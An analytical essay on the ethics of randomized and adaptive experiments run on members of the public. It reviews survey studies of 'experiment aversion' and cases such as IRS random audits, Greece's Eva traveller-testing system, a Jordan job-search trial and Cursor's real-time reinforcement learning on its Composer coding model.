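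Neither method accounts for how badly people need help. The Nash solution compares each group with what it could have achieved alone, so it makes no allowance for North being poorer. Both methods also take North's lack of an apprenticeship scheme as given. Baek and Farias regard this as a separate problem, since it would remain even if the office knew everything about the programmes. But the lack of a scheme is also why less is lost by experimenting in North.

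### Does a group that benefits have a complaint?

The 600 jobseekers who don't speak the local language well bear a much heavier burden per person than other jobseekers, but they also stand to gain. Their trial is expected to lose them four placements and bring them twelve in the first year alone. A member of the group who didn't know whether she would be among the first 200 would have good reason to accept the trial, because it would raise her chance of work from 30% to 31.3%.

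Leaving a group out of research can harm it more than including it. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) reports that women have more adverse drug reactions than men, yet few trials examine differences between the sexes. Vaccine trials have historically excluded pregnant women, which has often left them and their infants without protection against dangerous infections. Research guidelines call for a fair distribution of both burdens and benefits, and a group excluded from research to spare it the burdens may get few of the benefits.

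The objection is that people look for work as individuals. Of the 600, 200 get worse chances and the other 400 get better ones. A placement doesn't help the woman in B if it goes to someone else who happens to share her first language. She may not even think of these people as her group, since the office defined it. People in a trial benefit from its results only if they stay long enough to use them, as patients with a lifelong illness may.

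Both arguments are sound, but they address different questions. The group's gain gives the office a reason to run a separate trial for these jobseekers instead of relying on results from others. It doesn't justify making this woman one of the 200. For that, the office still needs to choose people fairly and keep the loss small enough. The first argument also fails if the benefit goes elsewhere. If the office tests B on people with poor language skills and then has money to offer it only to fluent speakers, the 600 will have borne the burden of testing a programme they will never use.

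North loses no more than it would have lost alone, so cooperation hasn't harmed it. Its complaint is that the cooperation is unfair, because South could take a quarter of the trials but doesn't, even though both districts would then be better off than if they had learned separately. This complaint has more force when a single agency runs both districts than when two towns merely read each other's reports.

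### The people easiest to experiment on

The subjects of the experiments with New York's work programmes, Georgia's medical charges, Homebase and Moving to Opportunity all had low incomes. An agency already has these people's records, controls something they need and seldom has to worry that they will go elsewhere. In the United States, it may not need their consent to experiment on them.

The Belmont Report warns researchers against selecting groups such as welfare patients because they are easy to reach or manipulate, rather than for reasons connected with the problem under study. It also says that publicly funded research should not rely unduly on groups unlikely to benefit from the results.

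In *Randomization in the tropics revisited* (2019), the economist Angus Deaton argues that most American welfare experiments served taxpayers who wanted to limit the cost of relieving poverty, not the poor people who took part. He adds that poor Americans can at least vote, whereas people who receive foreign aid have no influence over the donors.

The number of poor people in these experiments doesn't prove his point, because an office can't learn which programme helps jobseekers by testing programmes on people with secure jobs. That is a reason to use jobseekers in the trial of A and B, which may help others like them. Georgia also had a reason to study Medicaid patients, but the state stood to save money if those patients sought less care. An agency that tested debt-collection letters on benefit claimants, to find the best one for all taxpayers, would be choosing claimants only because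 it had their addresses.

Automated exploration adds to the problem because people who depend on an agency are subject to more of its decisions. Suppose software explores in one of every 60 decisions, chosen at random. Someone who files a single tax return has a 1.7% chance of being in an experiment that year. A claimant who is subject to 50 decisions a year, on appointments, payments and reminders, has a 57% chance of being in at least one experiment.

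## What do members of the public think of being experimented on?

Few of the people in these experiments had any say in them. Psychologists and economists have since asked thousands of other people what they think of such experiments. Their answers depend a good deal on whether researchers ask them to judge an experiment or to choose one.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which the education company Pearson randomly gave students at different schools one of three versions of its software. Two versions showed encouraging messages, and the third, like the existing software, showed none. The test drew public criticism, although nobody seems to have objected to the existing software, and hardly anyone would have objected if every student had received the messages. The students who saw no messages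 attempted more problems, so Pearson might have made its software worse if it had followed its instincts and given every student the messages without testing them.

### Two acceptable policies and an unacceptable test

To find out how common this reaction is, Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. Most were American residents who answer online surveys, and the rest were healthcare workers at Geisinger, a large health system in Pennsylvania. In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly catheter infections by reminding doctors of the standard precautions. Some read that the director would print the precautions on the back of doctors' badges, some that the director would put up posters, and the rest that the director would randomly assign patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Each person rated only one of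 these decisions, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). On average, the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The d was 0.94 between badges and the experiment, and 1.32 between posters and the experiment. Outside hospitals the gap was smaller. In a scenario about the design of autonomous cars, 12% of participants objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to a test comparing the two, and d was 0.44. The average d was also 0.44 for six scenarios on subjects such as genetic testing, retirement plans and extreme poverty. A seventh scenario, about basic income, showed no clear gap.

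Meyer and colleagues also asked people to explain their ratings and sorted the answers from four of the experiments. Among those who read about a test, about 24% complained of "playing with lives", treating people like "guinea pigs" or something similar, and 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made the second complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either. Of all participants, 9.5% thought the experts already knew what worked or ought to know. Randomization itself bothered at most 6% in any of these experiments.

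The word "experiment" may have put some people off, as Meyer and colleagues suggest. But a later study by Fischer and colleagues, with a representative sample of Germans, found no evidence that the word makes a policy evaluation less popular. Explaining the purpose of the test didn't help much. Some participants read that after a year the director would treat all patients in whichever way had the highest survival rate. They gave practically the same ratings as people who read nothing about how the director would use the results. The employment office defends its trial mainly by saying that it will use what it learns, which may reassure people less than the office expects.

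One scenario resembles an office where the choice of programme depends on which caseworker is free. At a walk-in clinic, some doctors prescribe one blood-pressure drug and others prescribe another, and patients see whichever doctor is available. Participants rated one doctor's decision to give all his patients drug A, to give them all drug B, or to test the drugs by assigning them at random. Although luck already determined which drug patients at the clinic got, participants rated the test lower than giving everyone the same drug (d = 0.64). A repeat of the study on another survey platform found a gap of only 0.15, which could be due to chance.

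The healthcare workers reacted much like everyone else, with an effect size (d) of about 0.86 in the hospital and drug scenarios. In an earlier survey at Geisinger, 98% of respondents agreed that care needs a health system that constantly learns from its own practice. People can evidently support learning in general and still object to a particular experiment.

### The experiment or its worst option?

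Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn had reached the opposite conclusion about experiments by companies. In the six studies of *Critical condition* (2020), people accepted an experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even when the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. If they rejected one of the policies, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly. In Esade Do Better's interview *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. People don't mind a test in which some employees get €5 for going, but they object to a test of a fine for not going because they dislike the fine itself.

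In *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn criticise the analysis by Meyer and colleagues. They imagine an experiment that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't tolerate dairy and another 30% are allergic to peanuts, 30% would object to each dessert, but 60% would object to the experiment, even if none of them objects to experiments in general.

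The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose half of jobseekers rate programme A at 5 and programme B at 3, the other half do the reverse, and everyone rates a trial at 3. Both programmes average 4 and the trial averages 3, so the trial looks worse than either programme, although nobody rates it below the programme they like less.

Meyer and colleagues' figures for the seven scenarios outside hospitals and clinics fit this explanation. In six of them, the share of people who objected to the test was smaller than the combined shares who objected to the two policies. In the seventh, about extreme poverty, the two figures were practically equal, at 35%. Each person had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate people's least-liked policies. They did this by pairing ratings of policy A with ratings of policy B, using a new survey of 99 people to judge how closely one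 person's two ratings usually agree. The average rating was 3.48 for the tests and 3.44 for the least-liked policies, so the aversion disappeared in this comparison.

They objected to the hospital and drug scenarios for a different reason, arguing that people were reacting to what the test revealed about the decision-maker. Only the people who read about the test learned that the hospital director knew of two ways to save lives and would use just one for each patient, for no stated reason. Likewise, Doctor Jones seemed unsure how to treat his patients only when he ran a test.

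Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) replied with five new studies in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. The 1,955 participants rated all three options side by side, so the researchers did not have to estimate which policy each person liked least.

| Scenario | Average rating of the test | Average rating of each person's least-liked policy | Ranked the test best | Ranked the test worst |
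|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.33 | 3.63 | 37% | 46% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.47 | 3.86 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.17 | 3.65 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.36 | 3.77 | 34% | 49% |
| Autonomous cars | 3.62 | 3.31 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people on average rated the test below even the policy they liked least. Two of the four, genetic testing and retirement plans, were among the scenarios where Dietvorst and colleagues had estimated no aversion. For autonomous cars, the test was rated above the least-liked policy, as their argument predicts. They had said beforehand that showing people all three options would not fix the flaws they saw in the hospital and drug scenarios, but that does not explain the results for genetic testing and retirement plans.

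Some people object to experiments as such. Across the five studies, 24% called the test inappropriate but objected to neither policy. People were also more divided than the average ratings suggest. At the walk-in clinic, 59% ranked the test as the best option, yet its average rating was below that of the least-liked drug policy because many of the others rated it very low.

The stricter criterion may also miss some aversion. A jobseeker who rates A at 5 and B at 3 has reason to rate a trial somewhere in between, because half of the participants get the programme she prefers and the office learns something. If she rates the trial at 3, she gives no weight to either advantage, yet she doesn't count as averse under this criterion. The criterion makes more sense for the dessert with peanuts, because an option that could seriously harm people is still unacceptable when only half of them get it.

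### Does the aversion hold elsewhere?

Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis tested these findings in seven further studies, reported in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023). According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they used several online platforms, recruited people in the United States and other Western countries, changed some of the wording and gave people more ways to respond. They found aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but no general aversion in the six modified studies.

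Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that the modified studies changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the results. Participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor's decision, rated each on six measures, and read about actions in the past rather than the present. Some of the measures did show aversion, and participants may have stopped paying attention during such a long questionnaire. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion that the effect isn't robust. But if rewording a scenario can remove the aversion, an agency can't infer from one survey how people will react to its own trial.

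In the largest study of attitudes to medical trials, *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,149 clinicians at Geisinger and 2,909 members of the public during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario and the group, between 28% and 57% of people rated the trial below both of the treatments or policies it compared, and between 6% and 35% rated it above both. Clinicians judged four of the trials and were clearly averse to two, one of mask rules and one of a safety checklist.

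Aversion was weakest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, where the average gap was too small to distinguish from chance. It was stronger for trials of mask rules and of reminders to doctors. Vogt and colleagues had thought the pandemic might make people more tolerant of trials, because nobody could think the right drug was already obvious, or less tolerant, because the need was so urgent. The results for drugs and vaccines fit the first idea better. A trial of ways to reopen schools also met with little aversion, so uncertainty about medicines can't be the whole explanation.

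They also report that in separate work many people objected to such experiments even when told that researchers would ask for consent. This makes it less likely that people object only because consent is missing.

### Asking voters

All the surveys discussed so far asked whether a decision was appropriate. In *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, Dur, Non and colleagues (2024) asked Dutch voters what they thought of experimenting as a way of making policy. Their 2,114 respondents came from a panel that represents the Dutch population well, whereas most of the American studies used people who happened to be available online. Each respondent considered four of six proposals with uncertain effects. For each proposal, they rated three options from 1 to 7: adopting it, rejecting it, or trying it on a random group first.

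| Proposal | Approved of experimenting | Approved of adopting | Approved of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More checks on tax evasion by large companies | 54% | 63% | 10% |
| A programme to help unemployed people find vacancies | 64% | 45% | 14% |
| Anonymous job applications at a municipality | 54% | 47% | 26% |
| More money to detect benefit fraud | 57% | 52% | 16% |
| Tougher policing of loitering | 58% | 49% | 17% |
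| Looser job-search rules for welfare recipients | 47% | 19% | 51% |

Respondents rated the experiment below both other options in only 4% of cases. This slightly understates the aversion, because someone who had already given an option the lowest score could not rate the experiment any lower. In the American studies, a decision-maker usually picks between two new policies, whereas the Dutch respondents compared a new policy with the existing one, as the employment office does with B and A. In that comparison, someone who doubts the new policy may see a limited trial as a cautious compromise.

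Support for an experiment was highest for the proposal to help unemployed people. That is encouraging for the employment office, but the Dutch proposal would give some people extra help and leave the others as they were. In its own trial, the office sends some people to a programme that it expects to do slightly worse than the usual one.

Support for experiments was strongest among people who had no firm view of the proposal. On the curve that Dur and colleagues fitted to the answers, support is about 3.9 among people who think the policy very bad, 5.4 among those who think it neither good nor bad, and 4.3 among those who think it very good. Voters therefore seem to apply a rough version of policy equipoise, based on their own uncertainty about the policy.

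Respondents were asked about a favourite party that wanted many more policy experiments, and 60% called this good while about 15% called it bad. About a third agreed with each of three objections: experiments are unfair because they treat people or companies unequally for a time, those involved often don't know about the experiment or haven't agreed to it, and experiments take too long. A quarter doubted that one could learn much from them. At least roughly as many people disagreed with each objection as agreed. Together, these four concerns explained about a quarter of the variation in general support, so many respondents must have had other reasons for their views.

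Voters underestimated how much other voters liked experiments, and many thought politicians avoid experiments for fear of losing votes. Dur and colleagues also surveyed 126 Dutch politicians and told about half of them the voters' views before asking for their own. Politicians who had underestimated public support became more favourable, by about a third of a point for every point of error, and those who had overestimated it became less favourable. Left-wing parties were overrepresented in the sample, and only about a fifth of the politicians invited took part. Still, the result suggests that politicians' stated views on experiments depend partly on what they believe voters want.

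Public approval of experiments depends on the method. Dur and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Cardon, who asked a representative sample of Americans and a sample of public administrators whether a city should evaluate a lead-removal programme with a randomized experiment or a quasi-experiment. A quasi-experiment compares groups that weren't assigned at random. Both samples strongly preferred it, though the administrators' preference was somewhat weaker. If people feel the same about programmes for jobseekers, they may prefer comparisons between districts or caseworkers, although these can be slower and easier to get wrong.

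### From judging to choosing

The difference between judging and choosing is clearest in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025). The researchers first gave 600 people in Germany hypothetical scenarios, each with a policy A, a policy B and a random test of the two. On average, 28% picked the test as the most morally appropriate option. The figure ranged from 8% for genetic testing to 46% for poverty relief, with autonomous cars at 21%. But 42% of other participants picked the test when asked which option they would choose if the decision were theirs.

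One scenario was based on a real German programme that gives low-income households vouchers to replace old refrigerators. To get more households to use the vouchers, the organizers could send a letter stressing what people lose by not taking part, or put a reminder inside the refrigerator. Of the participants, 39% thought a test comparing the two was the most appropriate option. But 61% said they would choose the test if the decision were theirs, and 69% wanted a policymaker to choose it.

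Chlond and colleagues then told 500 new participants that one person's vote, drawn at random, would decide what actually happened to 200 households in the programme. Participants could also vote to keep the existing letter, but 72% voted for the test. Among 75 officials and charity staff who work on such programmes, 67% did. Participants might later be invited to earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want good data. But support was about the same whether the chance of an invitation was 10% or 90%, so money probably wasn't the main reason.

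The rise from 61% to 72% was small enough to be chance. There is solid evidence that more people choose a test than call it the most appropriate option, and that real consequences do not reduce this support. The test may also be acceptable to more than the 39% who called it most appropriate, because respondents had to name one option and someone who named the letter may have found the test acceptable too.

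Chlond and colleagues conclude that moral judgements underestimate support for experiments, because people weigh their objections against the value of the information. Choices are probably the better guide to whether an agency can run a trial without a public outcry, but they are less helpful for deciding whether the trial is fair. A person who votes for a trial may still believe that it does some wrong to the people in it, just as a person who votes for a new road may believe that it wrongs those whose homes it destroys. The voters in this study also gave up nothing themselves, because any harm from the test fell on 200 poorer households. That harm was very small, since at worst a household missed out on a voucher.

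Across all six scenarios, people were more willing to support a test if the topic seemed less morally charged, and less willing if they thought experts already knew the answer. Like the Dutch results, this suggests that public support depends on whether people think the answer is still unknown.

### When the result disappoints

Exploration often shows that a new idea doesn't work. The employment office thinks B has an even chance of being worse than A, so there is a 50% chance it would have to announce that it sent 200 people to the worse programme.

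In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) studied how disappointing trial results affect public opinion. They had tested offering small sums to people in Illinois who opened college savings accounts, and found that it did not work. They then surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans and asked them to imagine that the trial had taken place in their own state. A third did not see any results, a third saw the disappointing results of a pilot, and the rest saw the same results with a short explanation of why such trials are useful even when the outcome is unexpected.

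At the start, 59% supported using randomized trials to evaluate policies, and the bad news hardly changed this. But people who saw the results lost trust in the competence and integrity of the agency that had run the trial. The explanation restored much of the lost trust in its competence, but did not restore trust in its integrity. The evidence for the loss of trust in competence is stronger, because the effect on integrity weakened when Briscese and List corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Trust in the governor's office also fell, although the governor had not run the trial.

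Officials may have more to fear from a failed trial than from a policy nobody evaluates. Among 143 state officials and others who run savings programmes, those who saw the disappointing results expressed slightly less interest in a meeting about future experiments (60% against 67%) and were less likely to click on a link to learn more about trials (4% against 11%). Both differences could be due to chance. Briscese and List (2026) have planned a follow-up to test whether bad news turns policymakers against evaluation or merely makes them doubt the study.

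An agency that explores constantly would have more failures as it tried more options. It could protect its reputation by keeping quiet about them, but then people could not know what it had learned by experimenting on them.

### Experiments that software runs

In all these studies, a person or an organization decides to run the experiment. This includes the scenario about autonomous cars, in which a human leader orders a test comparing policies on how to design the cars. None of the studies covers adaptive assignment, or a system that decides for itself when and on whom to experiment.

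In the closest study, *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) asked 499 American social media users about research in which academics send people messages, reply to their posts or change what they see. Of these users, 38% said it was extremely important whether participants know about a study, compared with 21% for the type of data collected and 11% for how long researchers collect it. They cared less about whether a researcher or an automated account delivered the treatment. But an automated account that sends a message a researcher has chosen is very different from a system that decides which jobseeker goes to which programme.

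The existing findings are mixed. People might favour changing the odds as results come in, because fewer people then receive the worse option. But they might also object that an adaptive system keeps experimenting after the first results have convinced those following them that the answer is known. Some may trust a caseworker's judgement more than a computer program's, or object more strongly to being a "guinea pig" when no person made that decision. Researchers could test this fairly easily by describing the same employment programmes to everyone and varying only whether a caseworker or a computer program assigns people and whether the odds change.

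A more basic gap is that none of the surveys describes a decision-maker who already expects one option to be slightly worse and will use it anyway. They describe options whose relative merits are unknown, or leave that unspecified. The woman at the employment office is in the situation they omit, with a 28% chance of work instead of 30%. The surveys don't show how many people would accept this, or how much worse the option would have to be before most people refused.

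### What approval can show

Suppose the employment office commissioned such a survey and 60% of the year's 12,000 jobseekers approved of its trial. If it then chose 200 people at random, about 80 would be people who had not approved. The majority cannot consent on their behalf, because consent is a person's own decision about what may happen to her, and a survey only measures what people think of a rule.

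MacKay and Chakrabarti argue that a government may test some policies without individual consent, provided it has the right to rule the people affected. A survey does not give it that right. Respondents usually answer in a few minutes, without hearing from the people affected, and no one can hold them to account. People also find it easy to approve of a test when the burdens fall on someone else. Most Dutch voters would readily support testing a new way of detecting benefit fraud, but few of them live on benefits. If claimants opposed the test and everyone else supported it, overall support would be high mainly because there are few claimants.

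Public disapproval doesn't settle whether an experiment is legitimate either. Some of it comes from a factual mistake, such as the belief that experts already know which of two untested policies works. People who object for that reason might change their minds if they learned that experts don't know. Meyer and colleagues also find it inconsistent to demand consent for testing two policies but not for imposing either one on everyone.

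That charge doesn't always hold. A patient may expect her doctor to give her the drug he thinks best for her, and a doctor who assigns drugs by chance isn't doing that. But if Doctor Jones has no evidence that either drug is better, giving everyone drug A is no more a judgement about what is best for her than tossing a coin would be. The objection is much stronger against the employment office, which has a view about which programme is better and acts against it.

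People may also have good reason to be wary of an experiment even when both policies sound harmless. After the Facebook and Zurich experiments, someone who hears that an organization has been experimenting on its users may reasonably wonder what else it hasn't told them. Distrusting experimenters can be sensible in general, even if it is sometimes mistaken.

Surveys are more useful when they ask the people who would be worse off and tell them what they would lose. Humphreys's suggestion of asking a sample of similar people whether they would agree does both. If nearly all jobseekers in the sample rejected a two-point loss, the office could hardly keep calling it minor. If nearly all accepted it, the office would have some evidence that reasonable people can accept the loss, though it would still have to treat fairly those who did not.

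High approval also makes it harder to justify not asking people for consent. If 7,200 of the 12,000 jobseekers approve of the trial, the office needs fewer than 3% of them to volunteer, so it would struggle to claim that too few would agree.

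## Where have systems explored on the public, and with what results?

Few agencies have let software explore, so few have had to ask for volunteers. Websites explore constantly, and an agency may make the mistake of buying methods because they worked for websites. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) call this the "advertisement fallacy" in *Beyond Ads*.

Public agencies usually wait much longer for results than an advertiser who wants clicks and learns within seconds whether it got one. Brazil's anti-corruption agency has to choose which local governments to audit next year before it has results from this year's audits, which can take years. Agencies also tend to have several aims. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency wants to catch the worst polluters, but it also needs to know how many firms break the rules, and it can't find that out by inspecting only the likely offenders.

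The results can also mislead. Two health inspectors may give the same restaurant very different scores, and a system that learns from these scores may keep directing inspections to areas with strict inspectors. Henderson and colleagues also describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals had treated them quickly and thoroughly. An advertiser can profit from a correlation without understanding it, but a hospital that relied on this one would give less care to patients who need extra care.

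The researchers still see a case for using systems that explore in government. Agencies already divide their effort between likely offenders and unknown ones, often by habit, and a written rule would let outsiders check how they do it. Varying treatment also lets an agency measure a new system's effects in use, which an assessment made beforehand can only predict. But most of the uses in the researchers' survey were proposals.

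### Audits of people who owe nothing

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has explored for decades without a bandit algorithm. Most of its audits target returns that look wrong, but its National Research Program also audits about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within income groups, and checks them almost line by line. One of two people with nearly identical returns may therefore have to produce receipts while the other hears nothing. The IRS tells the audited taxpayer in its opening letter that it picked her return at random, but she cannot decline the audit.

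The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to train the formula that picks returns for targeted audits. It does not train the formula on the targeted audits, which mainly cover the kinds of return the IRS already suspects.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether a single system could both find unpaid tax and estimate its total while auditing fewer honest taxpayers. Working with the IRS, they ran a simulation that treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers. Each year a program chose 600 returns out of more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. Nobody faced a new audit, because the IRS had already audited everyone in the data.

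| Method | Extra tax found | Audits that found under $200 | Bias in estimate of underpayment | Spread of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| UCB | $42.4m | 38.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Under random selection, about 319 of the 600 audits a year found less than $200, compared with 219 under the greedy method. The greedy method found the most money and troubled the fewest honest people, but it gave poor information about everyone else, and its estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16.4%. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut this bias to 6.1%. It also led to about eleven more fruitless audits a year and 5% less revenue, though the revenue loss was within the margin of error.

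The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment, selects groups with higher predictions more often, and then draws a return at random from the selected group. Because the IRS would know each return's chance of selection, it could weight the results, as Kilbertus and colleagues propose for loans. Weighting removes nearly all the bias, but the estimates vary widely. When bias and spread are combined, epsilon-greedy gives the closest estimate, with a typical error of about 10%, compared with 19% for greedy choice and 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling.

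Henderson and colleagues reject that choice for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. Averaging many estimates also reduces random scatter but not bias. Federal guidance from 2018 called for unbiased estimates from agencies, although later guidance gave them more freedom.

The UCB method audited people with incomes above $1 million especially often because its predictions were least certain for them, yet it found no more tax than the greedy method. More audits reduce the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, but rich people's underpayments may also vary widely, and more audits don't change that. If an exploration bonus rewards both kinds of uncertainty, the method keeps choosing the same small group for audits while learning little.

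Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was using this and related research to improve how it selects returns. The random audits still burden honest taxpayers, but the savings from a better method have so far been shown only in the simulation.

### Random checks on benefits and local governments

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food, also uses random sampling. Every month, each state checks whether a random sample of households received the right amount of benefits. Reviewers interview each selected household, which can lose its benefits if it refuses to cooperate, so a family that has done nothing wrong has to go through a review that its neighbours do not.

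The US Department of Agriculture estimated from these reviews that state overpayments equaled 9.3% of benefits in the 2024 fiscal year and underpayments equaled 1.7%. The department attributes most of the errors to honest mistakes by officials or households. Investigating only suspicious claims would have exaggerated fraud's share of the errors. It would also have missed most of the underpayments, because receiving too little is not a reason to suspect a household. Some randomly reviewed households are therefore owed money, which is rarely true of randomly audited taxpayers.

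After Brazil created its anti-corruption agency in 2003, the agency chose which local governments to audit by lottery. *Beyond Ads* cites a later analysis by Ash and colleagues, who found that choosing with a machine-learning model would have caught nearly twice as much corruption. That figure comes from records of the lottery audits rather than a live test. A country that switches to the model entirely will gradually lose the evidence it needs to tell whether the model still works, particularly if corrupt officials learn which patterns it flags.

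### Testing travellers in Greece

The best-known live deployment was Eva, a system Greece used from 6 August to 30 October 2020, before COVID-19 vaccines were available, to decide which arriving travellers to test. INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions* describes it as the first national-scale reinforcement learning system deployed against the pandemic. Reinforcement learning methods, which include bandit algorithms, learn from the results of their own choices. About 41,830 households arrived in or passed through Greece each day, and according to Medical Xpress (2021) the country tested about 17% of them, or some 7,100.

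Eva used travellers' country, region, age and gender, along with recent test results, to estimate their risk of infection. It allocated most tests to the types of traveller with the highest estimated risk, and some to types with little data so that infections among them wouldn't be missed. There weren't enough tests for everyone, so one tourist could be tested while another of the same age from the same city was not.

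Being tested was a small burden for a traveller unless the result was positive and she had to isolate. Exploration put other people at greater risk, because each test used on a little-known group was one that Greece could not use on someone more likely to be infected, who might then go on to a crowded hotel. Travellers could see that Greece was testing some arrivals, but they could not tell from the test why they had been chosen, since those whom Eva rated a high risk had the same swab as those about whom it had almost no data.

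Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) reports that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on countries' published epidemic figures would have. These comparisons are estimates, because Greece did not run the other methods alongside Eva.

Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta explain in *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System* that the system also had to produce reliable estimates of infection, which officials used to set travel rules for each country. The tests therefore affected later travellers who were never tested. Medical Xpress notes that some of Eva's main ideas resemble those that advertisers use on social media. The designers adapted these ideas for testing travellers. For instance, laboratory results could take two days, so the system had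 to account for tests already under way before it assigned more tests to the same kind of traveller.

### Job-search help in Jordan

A trial in Jordan in 2019 and 2020 more closely resembles the employment office case. J-PAL's *Job Search Assistance for Syrian Refugees in Jordan* reports a sample of 3,770 people, including Syrian refugees and local jobseekers. In *An adaptive targeted field experiment*, Caria and colleagues describe three kinds of help: a small cash grant, information, and psychological support. A comparison group received none of these.

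In this live trial, the researchers changed the odds of assignment as results came in, using a Tempered Thompson Algorithm, which mixes Thompson sampling with assignment at equal odds. If a fifth of the assignments had equal odds among four options, each option would keep at least a 5% chance however badly it seemed to be doing. The researchers used this mix to help the people in the trial while keeping enough of them in every group for a reliable comparison. The algorithm also estimated results separately for different kinds of people, using evidence about one kind to inform its estimates for the others. Two refugees with similar histories could still receive different help, or none, because of the draw or because one of them enrolled later.

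All three kinds of help had small immediate effects. Matching the help to each person raised employment by one percentage point, a 20% increase, which implies that about one person in twenty would have had a job without the matching. After four months, cash had a sizable effect on the employment and earnings of Syrian refugees.

This delay shows a weakness of adjusting the odds as results come in. The algorithm could respond only to early results, and the largest benefit came later. A system that followed the early results more closely might have moved refugees away from the option that eventually helped them most. Making a share of assignments at equal odds guards against this because it keeps people in every group until the later results arrive.

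The people who received nothing could have missed out on a job or income they needed, but the trial did not take away any help they already had. The researchers entered the trial in a public registry, which lets other researchers compare the plan with the results, but few refugees are likely to have read the entry.

### Rides to court in a simulation

Missing a court date in the United States can lead to severe penalties, including jail, and some people miss theirs because they have no way to get there. In *Learning to be fair*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ask how an agency that offers free rides should learn whom to help when it wants to both improve attendance and distribute its money fairly. They tested their method in simulations based on clients of the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, so the test did not affect whether any client got a ride.

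A common approach is to give rides to the people with the largest expected benefit per dollar, while spending the same amount per person on every demographic group. Suppose an agency has $6,000 and two groups of 500 clients. Rides cost $10 each for the first group, who live near the court, and $40 for the second, who live farther away. Equal spending buys 300 rides for the first group and 75 for the second, or 375 in all. If rides help everyone equally, attendance is highest when the agency gives everyone in the first group a ride and spends the rest on 25 people in the second, for a total of 525 rides. If one ride in ten prevents a missed court date, equal spending leads to 15 more missed dates than this plan, which leaves 95% of the second group without a ride.

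Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose asking the people concerned how much attendance they would give up for more equal spending, and then searching for the policy that best fits their answers, instead of applying a fixed rule. The system explores by acting on optimistic estimates of what a ride would achieve, much as UCB does. In the simulations, people did better during the learning period than they would have in an ordinary randomized trial, and the system often found a good policy sooner.

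In a live version, a client who gets no ride because the system is trying out a different allocation may miss her hearing and go to jail. The study shows that a system can explore and still distribute benefits fairly, but not how clients would fare if the rides' real effects differed from those in the simulations.

### AI products that learn from their users

Companies already run such systems on paying customers. The coding tool Cursor has an AI model, Composer, that writes and edits programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, explains how the company trains the model on live users' reactions.

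In each round, the company collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from users' work with the current version. It converts users' reactions into scores and adjusts the model to make well-received behaviour more likely. It then tests the new version for serious faults and releases it to users if it passes. A round takes about five hours, so a programmer may work with several versions in a day.

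Similar users get different treatment for two reasons. The company runs split tests, in which some people get the old model and others the new one. The model's answers also involve chance, so two programmers who make the same request can get different edits. If one keeps the edit and the other complains, the next version will be more likely to make edits like the first one. The company learns from this variation as it would from an experiment, although nobody designed it as one.

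In the split test, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest for each user, but the company can repeat the process many times. A user who gets a bad version may lose an afternoon or put faulty code into a product that other people rely on. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a new version can be worse in unexpected ways, which is why they test it first.

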